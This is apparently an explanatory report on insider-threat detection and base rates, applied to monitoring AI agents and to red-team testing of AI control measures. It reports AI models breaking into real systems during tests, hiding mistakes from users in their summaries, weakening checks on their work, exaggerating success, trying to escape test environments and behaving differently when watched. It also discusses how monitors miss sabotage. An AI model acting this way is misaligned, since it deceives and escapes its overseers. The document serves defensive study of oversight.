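The most detailed figures on human insiders come from Google, which has used its own detection system since 2018. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out that a company might record ten million events a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its analysts would receive 10,000 false alerts daily. Google wanted its system to give analysts about ten cases a day.

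Facade scores each file access based on who has opened the file before and whom the employee works with. It gives a high score when someone in advertising opens a chip design used by a team they have no connection to, but not when a chip designer opens one that close colleagues use. Google had too few real malicious insiders to learn from, so it trained Facade by pairing one employee's accesses with another employee's job and colleagues, which produced many billions of artificial mismatches.

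To test the system, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, such as plans for the company's next device. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade could detect such attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users per day. That matches the target, at most ten people a day in a workforce of 100,000.

Those ten people a day still have to be compared with the base rate of real insiders. If the system caught one real insider a day, it would flag up to ten innocent people for each one. If it caught one a year, it would flag up to 3,650. An investigator may be able to clear most of them quickly by checking what they were working on, so Google may find this acceptable even though an agency would not accept 3,650 failed polygraphs.

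The figures are Google's own. Google asked the volunteers to look outside their normal work, which is what Facade is designed to notice, but many real spies stay within theirs. Reidy described the FBI's cases as authorised people doing authorised things for malicious purposes. A spy who copied only the files they used every day would look normal to Facade. The system also disregards unusual activity that several similar employees share, on the assumption that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one.

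## Base rates when the suspects are copies of one model

Facade disregards unusual activity that several similar employees share, which would be dangerous if applied to AI agents. If a thousand copies of a model start opening files they don't need, they may share a harmless habit or a harmful goal, and Facade's rule would ignore the activity in either case. Before searching its agents for insiders, a company has to decide whether to count models, running copies or actions.

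### Models, copies and actions

Suppose each of 10,000 employees independently has a 10% chance of being disloyal. The expected number of disloyal employees is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a 10% chance that the model is badly disposed, meaning that it would deliberately do harm given a good opportunity. The expected number of bad copies is also 1,000, but the actual number will be either 10,000 or zero.

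Harmful actions can be rare even if every copy of a model is disposed to cause harm, because most tasks may give the model nothing to gain by it. Such a model might do 99,999 tasks in 100,000 exactly as asked.

The number of suspects after an incident also depends on whether the investigator counts copies or models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, so counting copies gives about 700 suspects, while counting models gives little more than one.

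Copies with the same disposition don't always act alike. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In one of them, an internal research model identified its target as a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original run alone would have given too favourable an impression of it.

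The choice of unit greatly affects false alarms. The first two rows below use tables from National Academies Press, which give the false positive index for a test that has an accuracy index of 0.90 and catches 80% of harmful cases. The third row extends the calculation to a lower base rate.

| What the test judges | Assumed base rate | Innocent cases flagged per harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1 in 1,000 | 208 |
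| Models | 1 in 10 | 1.9 |
| Actions | 1 in 100,000 | about 20,800 |

A test of whole models looks much better than a test of actions, but only because of the assumed base rate of 1 in 10. A company that uses only one or two models also can't average its mistakes over many, and if it wrongly clears a bad model, every copy stays in use.

### A million tasks with ten harmful ones

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 111,000.

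Bayes' theorem works here just as it does for staff, but the number of alarms is a misleading measure of how often the model does harm. Suppose a new version does harm once in 1,000 tasks, so that 1,000 of the million are harmful. The monitor raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Harm is 100 times as common as before, but total alarms have risen by only 9%. A manager who looked only at the total might attribute the rise to a busy week. To notice the change, the company has to investigate enough alarms to know how many are real.

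Lesser misconduct produces a better ratio of true to false alarms because it is more common. If 2% of the million tasks involved some breach of the rules, the same monitor would raise 18,000 true alarms and 9,800 false ones. Most of the flagged tasks would then involve real breaches, but most of those breaches might not matter much.

### Judging the model after one incident

A confirmed incident is also evidence about the model that caused it. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is badly disposed at 10%, and assumes that even harmless models cause one confirmed incident per 100,000 tasks by mistake. The model then completes 10,000 tasks with one confirmed incident.

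If a bad model would cause an incident once in 1,000 tasks, seeing only one in 10,000 should make the developer less worried. A bad model would produce ten incidents in 10,000 tasks on average, and the chance of exactly one is about 10 × *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or 0.045%. A harmless model would produce 0.1 incidents on average, and the chance of exactly one is 0.1 × *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 9%. A harmless model is therefore about 200 times as likely to produce this record, and the chance that the model is bad falls from 10% to about 0.06%.

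If a bad model would offend only once in 10,000 tasks on average, the chance of exactly one incident in that many tasks is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%. That is about four times the chance for a harmless model, so the probability that the model is bad rises to about 31%.

The results differ because the record includes 9,999 clean tasks as well as the incident. If a bad model would offend often, the incident multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 100, but the clean tasks divide them by about 20,000. If a bad model would offend rarely, the incident multiplies the odds by only 10, but the clean tasks divide them by only about 2.5, because a rare offender would have a mostly clean record anyway.

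More incidents reduce the difference:

| Incidents in 10,000 tasks | Chance the model is bad, if bad models offend once in 1,000 tasks | Chance the model is bad, if bad models offend once in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 98% |

A developer won't know which kind of bad model to expect. If it splits its initial 10% probability that the model is bad equally between the two kinds, one incident raises that probability to about 18%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the kind that rarely does harm, because seeing only one incident mostly rules out the kind that does harm often.

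Staged tests can't show which column applies. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 through 150 simulated runs of a security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its instructions, and it took a severely harmful action in 82% of them. But Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. If they arose once in 1,000 tasks, the model would take such an action about once in 1,200 tasks, close to the first column, and if once in 10,000, about once in 12,000, close to the second.

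The result also depends on how often harmless models cause incidents. If honest mistakes led to a confirmed incident once in 10,000 tasks instead of once in 100,000, one incident would leave the chance that the model is a rare offender at 10%, because a harmless model would be just as likely as a rare offender to have that record.

The developer must also avoid counting one event several times. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a disused German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those actions amount to far fewer than 17,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model. In the second column of the table, treating one event as three would raise the estimated chance that the model is bad from 31% to 98%.

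### A model that behaves well when watched

The calculation assumes that a bad model misbehaves at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. If a bad model behaves exactly like a harmless one whenever it expects a check, the two are equally likely to produce any given record the developer sees. The chance that the model is bad then stays at 10% no matter how many tasks the developer reviews.

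The developer would have a similar problem if only some bad models did this. Suppose half of them behave like harmless models whenever anyone might be watching, while the other half offend once in 1,000 tasks. Seeing only one incident in 10,000 tasks would lower the chance that the model is bad only from 10% to about 5%, instead of to 0.06%. Ten million clean tasks wouldn't lower it much further, because they could rule out only the half that offends openly.

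In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the alignment test results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not detected, and suspected there was more.

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse too. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only when they had stated that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the figure may overstate what they would do in a real system. If a developer doesn't know whether a test made a model behave better or worse, it can't correct for the effect by adding a margin in one direction.

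Records of ordinary work avoid some of this difficulty because they contain no staged test for the model to recognise. But the model may expect its employer to record this work too. If it assumes that someone might review everything, it can act as if it is being watched without recognising a test.

### What developers have counted

Shah and Flynn report that the majority of the events Google DeepMind's prototype monitor flagged in about a million coding tasks were not adversarial, but their announcement doesn't say how many events were flagged, how many reviewers confirmed or how many the monitor missed. "The majority" could be 51 events out of 100 or 9,990 out of 10,000. DeepMind measures coverage, the share of activity it monitors, and recall (sensitivity), but the announcement gives no value for either. DeepMind also judged intent itself, using its own list of threats, and a hostile model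 would have good reason to make sabotage look like a misunderstanding. The finding therefore shows that innocent explanations are common but can't rule out hostile ones.

Anthropic published more complete counts in July 2026, reporting three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The break-ins involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The rate is about one in 47,000 counting break-ins, or one in 23,500 counting the runs involved.

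Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model did and how it reasoned, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, whether or not they suggested harm, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

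Four incidents in 481 million is one in about 120 million, far below the July rate. The rate was lower because the wider search included a great deal of work outside security testing, not because the models had become thousands of times safer. To estimate how likely a break-in is when a model has the chance, Anthropic would need to count only the transcripts in which a break-in was possible. Anthropic's own model also did most of the work of reviewing the transcripts. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

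Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their working summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The drop is encouraging if OpenAI monitored both models equally well. The share of tasks affected may differ from these rates, since a long task may produce several summaries. OpenAI also warned that the six incidents it disclosed at the same time do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

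The largest reported incident count is the least informative because it comes without a total number of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a figure that Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) traces to unnamed sources in an Axios report. Most of the results are not public, and the sources knew of no tangible harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* explains that companies may conduct hundreds of thousands of runs, so a small percentage can produce a large count. For example, 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 4% in 500,000 runs, but about 0.004% in a collection as large as Anthropic's 481 million transcripts.

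Some of those runs were also designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but it could not complete those tasks without escaping, so that figure can't be applied to ordinary work.

Outside researchers have studied ordinary work more directly. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's staff, for agents that weakened checks on their work without permission or exaggerated their success. Severe cases of each occurred in about 2% of the public sessions, compared with 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively, of the staff sessions.

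The models handled different, non-random parts of the data, so the study can't show whether the gap came from the models, the users or the work, but it does show that a company shouldn't use someone else's base rate. An AI model made the judgements, a second model challenged those it had rated severe, and Transluce's researchers reviewed the disagreements.

Automatic judgements need this kind of checking. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small study of four coding agents, reports that a blind human review rejected all 31 raw findings from an automatic checker. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 sessions, reports systematic false positives after a single automatic pass. Some flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, and others attributed a failure to the agent when the software hadn't read the files that would have explained it. The researchers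 added a second pass to remove such cases.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many faults a monitor misses. This works when faults are common. But in the example of a million tasks, the monitor misses one harmful task among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

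Outsiders may eventually get some of the missing totals. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the activity that matters and whether staff review the alarms properly, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

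### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can do lasting damage to an employee's career, as happened in the CIA's unresolved polygraph cases. Wrongly stopping an AI task is easier to reverse, because the company can have a person review the task and let it continue, or restart it with a fresh copy of the model.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm and costs $60 an hour. The 10,000 false alarms in the worked example would take 833 hours and cost $50,000, or about $5,600 for each of the nine harmful tasks caught. That is worth paying if each task would have destroyed a production database. No employer could investigate 10,000 innocent employees for $50,000, even if it ignored the harm to them. A company can therefore accept a much higher ratio of false alarms to real ones for AI tasks than for staff.

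The monitoring also costs money. OpenAI expects its expanded monitoring to increase the company's use of computing power by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Unlike tasks, people can complain when they are wrongly stopped. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned user accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. These were customers rather than staff, and many wrongly banned users may not have appealed, but the appeals gave Anthropic some evidence of its mistakes. The only sign of a wrongly stopped task may be a delay, so a company has to look for such errors itself.

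False alarms do little harm only while the company treats each one as a warning about a single task. If it suspects the model itself, it may have to suspend every copy. Wrongly suspending one of 10,000 employees temporarily removes 0.01% of an employer's workforce, whereas a company that wrongly suspends its only model loses all its AI workers at once.

### Why reviewers still get tired

False alarms take up people's attention even when they cost little to review. If the million tasks were a single day's workload, the company would need about 104 people working eight hours each to review the alarms. Each reviewer would see about 96 alarms a day and a real one roughly every 12 working days. Axelsson's warning about operators losing faith in an alarm concerned systems where fewer than half the warnings were false, whereas more than 99.9% would be false here.

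Tired reviewers make a monitor less sensitive in practice. If they dismiss half the real alarms, a monitor that flags 90% of harmful tasks stops only 45% of them. The company might never notice, because a wrongly dismissed alarm looks the same in the records as a correctly dismissed one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes something similar in the review of its training environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It flagged over 10% of those in use during a month-long freeze, for problems such as tasks a model could pass by cheating. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say the reviewers were tired, and they may have applied loose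 criteria or wanted to keep their projects moving. But they dismissed some real faults even though such faults were far more common there than harmful tasks are in the worked example.

Watching agents continuously wouldn't solve the problem. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time. They mostly gave the agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards.

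A company can send people fewer alarms by adding a second automatic check. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would review about 100 false alarms and eight true ones, which two people could manage in a day. However, the two checks together would miss two harmful tasks instead of one. If both checks flag the same harmless behaviour, many more than 100 false alarms will remain.

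Even a low flag rate can produce too many alarms to review. The security firm Codenotary monitors more than three million AI-agent interactions a day and flags about 7%, or 210,000, according to Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry*. Reviewing them at one minute each would occupy more than 400 people full time. Codenotary sells the monitoring software, and its flags include agents that merely use too much computing power, so the number of dangerous actions is probably far smaller.

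Copies of one model tend to repeat the same harmless habits, which gives the company another way to spend less time reviewing false alarms. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from agents deleting their own temporary files. A reviewer could examine a few dozen, conclude that the habit is harmless and set the monitor to ignore it, cutting the queue by more than half. But if the model ever used a similar deletion to hide something, the monitor would ignore that too, in every copy. The company would do better to change the agents' instructions so that they leave temporary files alone, since the monitor could then keep flagging deletions.

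## Testing defences by playing the insider

Insiders attack so rarely that an organisation can go years without learning whether its defences would stop one. Many organisations therefore ask a red team to play the adversary and see how far it gets.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has regularly staged mock attacks on American nuclear plants since 1991, in what it calls force-on-force inspections. Each plant now faces one every three years, compared with about one every eight years before September 2001, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Plants also hold their own exercises in the years between.

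NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walk around the site, learn where the guards would stand and talk through possible attacks over a mock-up of the plant. They then plan attacks on the weak points they found, with help from active-duty special forces. A team of mock attackers carries out the attacks with simulated weapons and explosives. One set of guards plays the defenders while another protects the plant as usual.

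The nuclear industry hires the mock attackers, but they train to the NRC's standards and must be separate from the plant's guards (NRC, 2013). Before 2001, plants often used their own security officers as attackers.

The attackers win if they reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC rates an exercise effective if the guards carry out the plant's defence plan properly, ineffective if they do not, and marginal if the attackers destroy only part of a target set. Of 33 exercises in 2025, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

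After a failure, inspectors stay at the plant until it has temporary protection. The NRC then reviews the plant's long-term repairs and may cite it for violations. But the penalties seem mild, since all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to findings in the lowest category, "very low" significance.

Plants used to do much worse. By 1998, the attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though owners had strengthened their defences beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC's security rules.

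In April 2026 the NRC decided to stop running the exercises itself after the current cycle ends in 2028. It will instead observe a single exercise run by each plant (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (NRC, 2026) says that the wider overhaul of inspections will need about half the previous resources, and that the agency will keep the power to approve attack scenarios. Lyman objects that a plant running its own test has too many ways to help its guards win.

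### Guards who had seen the plan

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). On 26 June 2003, its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. The site manager became suspicious when the guards won all four, because computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two guards in the test had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and said nobody should rely on them.

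Several current and former guards told the inspectors that cheating had gone on since the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose. Some guards had allegedly put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, so that they could not be "killed". The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them. Two employees accused of involvement denied passing on any secret information.

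The company that supplied the guards had also helped to plan the tests. The inspectors asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both.

Y-12 had a similar problem in August 2012, which Friedman (2012) examined in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*. Inspectors were testing the guards' knowledge and skills after a security breach the month before. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". They said they had not noticed its heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general doubted their claim that nobody had meant to cheat, but could not disprove it.

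### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

In 2015, auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to get forbidden items past airport screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the department. A checkpoint failed if it let an item through.

The department's inspector general described the tests to Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015). His auditors, who had no special knowledge or training, tested eight airports of different sizes, and the results were "disappointing and troubling" at all of them. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and some layers of security were missing.

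John Roth could not give figures because the results were classified. The well-known figure of 67 failures in 70 tests comes from officials who spoke to ABC News (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one test, screeners searched a man who had set off an alarm and missed the fake explosive taped to his back. ABC News also reported failures at "dozens" of airports, whereas Roth said his office had tested eight, so other details in the ABC report may not be exact either. The official account does support the report's main claim that screeners did very badly.

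The Secretary of Homeland Security called in TSA's leaders within a day of seeing the first results and ordered a plan to correct the faults. Roth reported significant changes to leadership, training and policy by November.

TSA has been slower to fix problems found in its own covert tests. Its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to a new repair process from 2015 onwards, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, according to a GAO report quoted by Defense Daily. GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work. A more recent undercover audit found serious weaknesses, and five months later the agency had still not responded, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

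### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into doing something harmful, such as clicking a malicious link or entering a password. Many employers test their own staff with harmless imitations, and an employee who does what the email asks fails the test.

Steve Kelly, the former FBI agent, admits he fell for one of these tests himself. He says the usual consequence is a short online course, and he has never heard of anyone losing their job over it. The employer also learns from the results where its staff need more training.

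These emails test for carelessness, which makes a person an unwitting insider. They don't test loyalty, since a spy may be as good as anyone at spotting a suspicious link.

### Why employers rarely run stings on random staff

An investigator could test an employee's loyalty by posing as a foreign agent and offering to buy secrets. Police and intelligence agencies run stings like this, but Kelly says they need good grounds to suspect the person first. Choosing an employee at random would be "highly unusual".

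Stings are expensive, partly because persuading someone to betray secrets is slow, skilled work. Investigators also risk entrapment, inducing a person to commit a crime they were not otherwise disposed to commit. American employees also have constitutional rights that limit what the government may do to them.

Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, ran a sting on everyone at $50,000 each, for a total of $500 million. If half the spies took the bait, the agency would catch five. But if a skilled investigator could also talk one in 200 loyal employees into selling something, the agency would catch about 50 more people who might never have done so otherwise. They would make up more than 90% of those caught.

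Real spies might also refuse the offer. Shlegeris told Kelly that FBI insiders who sell secrets usually work hard to hide their identities and seldom agree to sell when a stranger approaches them in a bar. An implausible sting would make anyone suspicious.

A developer has much more freedom with a model than with an employee, because a model has no constitutional rights. Redwood Research thinks that developers can also set more aggressive and realistic traps for models, because a model has less access to the outside world. An employee who receives a strange offer can go home and look into it, but a model may see only what the developer shows it. The developer can also spread the expense of the traps over every copy of the model.

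Entrapment law may not protect a model, but the reasoning behind it still matters. If a trap pressures a model hard enough, the result may be weak evidence of what the model would do without that pressure.

### How control researchers score a defence

Stings test whether an insider is disloyal, but control researchers mainly want to know whether the defences would hold if the model were disloyal. They therefore ask people, or a model instructed to attack, to play the hostile model, rather than waiting for the real one to misbehave. This red team gets the access the real model would have and tries to cause a kind of harm that the researchers have defined in advance.

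Kelly points out that airport tests are easy to run because screeners are looking for something specific. A gun either gets through or it doesn't. Sabotage in code can be much harder to recognise, even afterwards. But a red team knows which of its own actions it meant to be harmful, so the researchers can count the ones the defence missed, which they usually can't do with records of ordinary work.

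The researchers also measure how much useful work gets done while the defence is running, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by blocking everything. Airport checkpoints also have to keep passengers moving, and TSA had to screen more than 1.8 million a day in 2015. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the reforms that followed that year's tests led to longer queues in early 2016.

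Suppose a company tests two defences for a coding agent and gets these results:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks | 95% | 80% |
| Strict checks | 80% | 99% |

If each completed task is worth $10, the strict checks cost the company $15,000 in lost work for every 10,000 tasks. If a hostile model would attack once in 10,000 tasks, the light checks would let through 0.2 attacks on average and the strict checks 0.01. The strict checks are therefore worth having if a successful attack would cost more than about $79,000 ($15,000/0.19).

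That calculation assumes the model is hostile. If the company put the chance of this at one in ten, the strict checks would pay for themselves only if an attack cost more than about $790,000. For a company like RobotCorp, which is worried about losses above $10 million, the strict checks would be the better choice either way.

### When the red team fails

A red team that succeeds has found a real weakness, provided it had no unfair help. The airport results were especially worrying because the auditors were untrained. If they could get forbidden items through, a well-prepared terrorist probably could too.

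A red team may fail to beat a defence simply because the team is not good enough. The TSA's own testers were better prepared than most. Fishel and colleagues report that John Pistole, then head of the agency, called them "super terrorists" in 2013 because they knew exactly how the checkpoints worked. Catching these testers every time would have given passengers good reason to feel safe, more so than catching an untrained auditor every time.

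An AI red team can be too weak. People may be worse at writing subtle code than the model they are imitating, and an older model may be less capable than the one the company is about to use. The company could ask the new model to attack the company's defences, but a hostile model might hold back. Training the new model to succeed at the attack, as Shlegeris suggests, reduces this risk but may not bring out its full ability.

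The number of attempts also matters, as it does when a developer vets a model. If a nuclear plant wins both exercises in an inspection, the inspectors can say with 95% confidence only that attackers would win fewer than 78% of such exercises. If the plant wins a single exercise, the figure is 95%. Such a small test can reveal a serious weakness, but it is poor evidence that a plant has none.

AI tests are much cheaper to repeat than live exercises. Each live exercise at Y-12, a DOE site, cost $50,000 to $85,000, whereas a developer can run thousands of simulated attacks. But the simulated attacks may not be independent. If the red team has only five ideas and tries each 600 times, the test is closer to five attempts than to 3,000, and a hostile model might think of an attack that the red team didn't.

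### When the test is too easy to recognise

The NRC tells nuclear plants in advance about force-on-force inspections, for safety reasons and so that they can arrange two sets of guards. The exercises may therefore overstate how well the guards would do without notice.

Covert tests are supposed to avoid this, but news of them can spread. According to HSToday, GAO asked TSA to look into what might affect the secrecy of the tests TSA officials ran at airports.

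With models, the corresponding problem is evaluation awareness. It affects a test of the defences differently from a test of the model's own behaviour, because a red team is instructed to attack and it doesn't matter if it knows the attack is a test. The results may still be too good if the monitor recognises the test and becomes stricter than usual. A company can check by comparing the share of harmless tasks the monitor flags during the test and in ordinary use. If it flags 1% in ordinary use and 5% during the test, its score for catching attacks is probably too high.

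The model's awareness matters much more when developers test how it behaves of its own accord. Results from Dawn Song's team and Anthropic suggest that this awareness can make a model behave better or worse.

Developers can learn more by running the same test at several levels of realism. Suppose a model never does harm when it recognises a test, and does harm in a share *p* of the runs it takes to be real. If it recognises a share *u* of the runs, the developer will measure a harm rate of

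(1 − *u*) × *p*.

In a crude version of the test, the model might recognise 80% of runs as tests and do harm in 2% of all runs. In a more realistic version, it might recognise 40% and do harm in 6%. Both results imply that *p* is 10%, five times the rate of harm observed in the crude test.

The developer has to estimate *u* from what the model writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it had actually recognised 90% of the crude runs and 70% of the realistic ones, the same harm rates would imply that *p* is 20%. Making a test more realistic may also change other things, such as the task's difficulty. The estimate is therefore rough, but if the harm rate rises as the test becomes more realistic, the developer has a strong reason not to trust the lowest figure.

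If the model does more harm when it recognises a test, the measured rate of harm will instead be too high. A model that recognised half of its test runs, and did harm in 30% of those and 1% of the rest, would have a measured rate of 15.5%. Its rate in real work might be close to 1%, and the developer could waste a great deal of effort on the wrong problem.

### Defences that change after the test

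A good result applies only to the defence the red team faced. Some guards at Y-12 said managers used to replace weaker guards with better ones before an exercise and keep extra armed guards on standby. To stop the use of standby guards, the guard company later began recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions.

An AI company could do something similar. It could pick an unannounced time, record which monitor was running, what permissions the agents had and how many reviewers were on duty, and then test that exact setup. If it tested the monitor with ten alert reviewers but normally had two tired ones, the result would be too optimistic. It would need to test again whenever it introduced a new model or permission, as RobotCorp does.

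Companies also need to test again after repairing a weakness, because repairs do not always work. Roth's office found in 2014 that TSA had not improved its screening of checked baggage since 2009, despite spending more than $550 million.

The second test needs new attacks, because a monitor trained on the red team's earlier attacks will do well on them, just as guards will do well on questions whose answers they have studied. Suppose a red team writes 200 attacks, and the company uses 100 of them to improve its monitor. If the monitor then catches 98 of those but only 60 of the other 100, the company should expect it to catch about 60% of similar attacks. The people who train the monitor should not see the other 100 until the test is over.

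## What happens after a suspected insider is found

An employer that suspects someone has to find out whether it has the right person. The FBI got this badly wrong when it was looking for a spy who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. He sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) covers his spying and the search for him.

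### The search for Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first approached Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He stopped spying in 1981, after his wife found him reading a Soviet message in their basement. He volunteered to the KGB in 1985, stopped again in 1991, and resumed in 1999. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and the Soviets executed at least three of them.

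Hanssen was often careless. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen had $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer and told a supervisor, who did nothing. Hanssen later broke into his colleagues' computers and told managers he was showing a security flaw. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer.

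His managers accepted each excuse, and nobody recorded these breaches in his personnel or security file, so nobody saw them together.

The FBI had known since 1986 that something was wrong, because the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources in the KGB. A task force tried to list everyone at the bureau who had known about these sources, but the records were too poor. The task force reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had investigated none of the employees who knew about them.

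After arresting Aldrich Ames in 1994, the FBI searched for another spy, who was reportedly even more damaging. Investigators decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA, and they settled on Brian Kelley, an officer there. The inspector general calls him only "the CIA suspect".

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considers this first choice understandable. But the FBI became convinced of Kelley's guilt even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence. Some of his behaviour had looked suspicious, and investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had identified him. In a 70-page report to the Justice Department, they treated him as a proven spy and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report gave no indication that several senior FBI managers had serious doubts.

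In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system and learned Kelley's name within a day. He decided to warn the KGB to "save" Kelley, which was one of his reasons for returning to espionage. He also searched the system for his own name and address. The system could log such searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

Prosecutors were still reviewing the case against Kelley in late 2000 when the FBI received information identifying Hanssen. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later exonerated Kelley.

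### Fixing on one suspect

The failure to find evidence should have made the FBI less sure about Kelley. Suppose investigators began with a 60% chance that he was the spy, and that an investigation as long as theirs would find conclusive evidence against a guilty person 80% of the time. When it found none, the chance should have fallen to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23%.

The other 77% belonged to somebody else. Yet the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search until it learned about Hanssen.

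If investigators assume that a skilled spy leaves no evidence, finding none doesn't change how likely they think it is that the suspect is a spy, so no investigation could ever clear an innocent suspect. A developer has the same difficulty with a model that might behave well whenever it expects to be checked.

The FBI was also reluctant to believe that the spy could be one of its own. The inspector general wanted the FBI to create a permanent unit to look for spies inside the bureau and to give a senior counterespionage post to someone from the CIA or another agency. He also wanted Justice Department prosecutors to participate fully in an investigation once it focused on a particular person.

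The mistake could have sent Kelley to prison, since Hanssen received a life sentence for the crimes the FBI had attributed to Kelley. It also used up years of investigators' time and left Hanssen free to spy. In his last two years of spying, he gave the Russians information about two more FBI sources in their intelligence services.

### What an employer does about a suspect

An employer usually responds in four steps, though they can overlap:

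1. Restrict the suspect's access.
2. Investigate.
3. Dismiss or prosecute.
4. Assess the damage.

Restricting access prevents further harm, but it may also warn the suspect, who can then destroy evidence or flee. The FBI avoided warning Hanssen by offering him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. He started on 13 January 2001. A month later, agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hiding place. Six days later, they arrested him just after he had left a package for the Russians.

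To investigate a leak, an employer needs a list of everyone who could have seen the leaked material. The FBI often couldn't make one because it did not keep track of its most sensitive documents.

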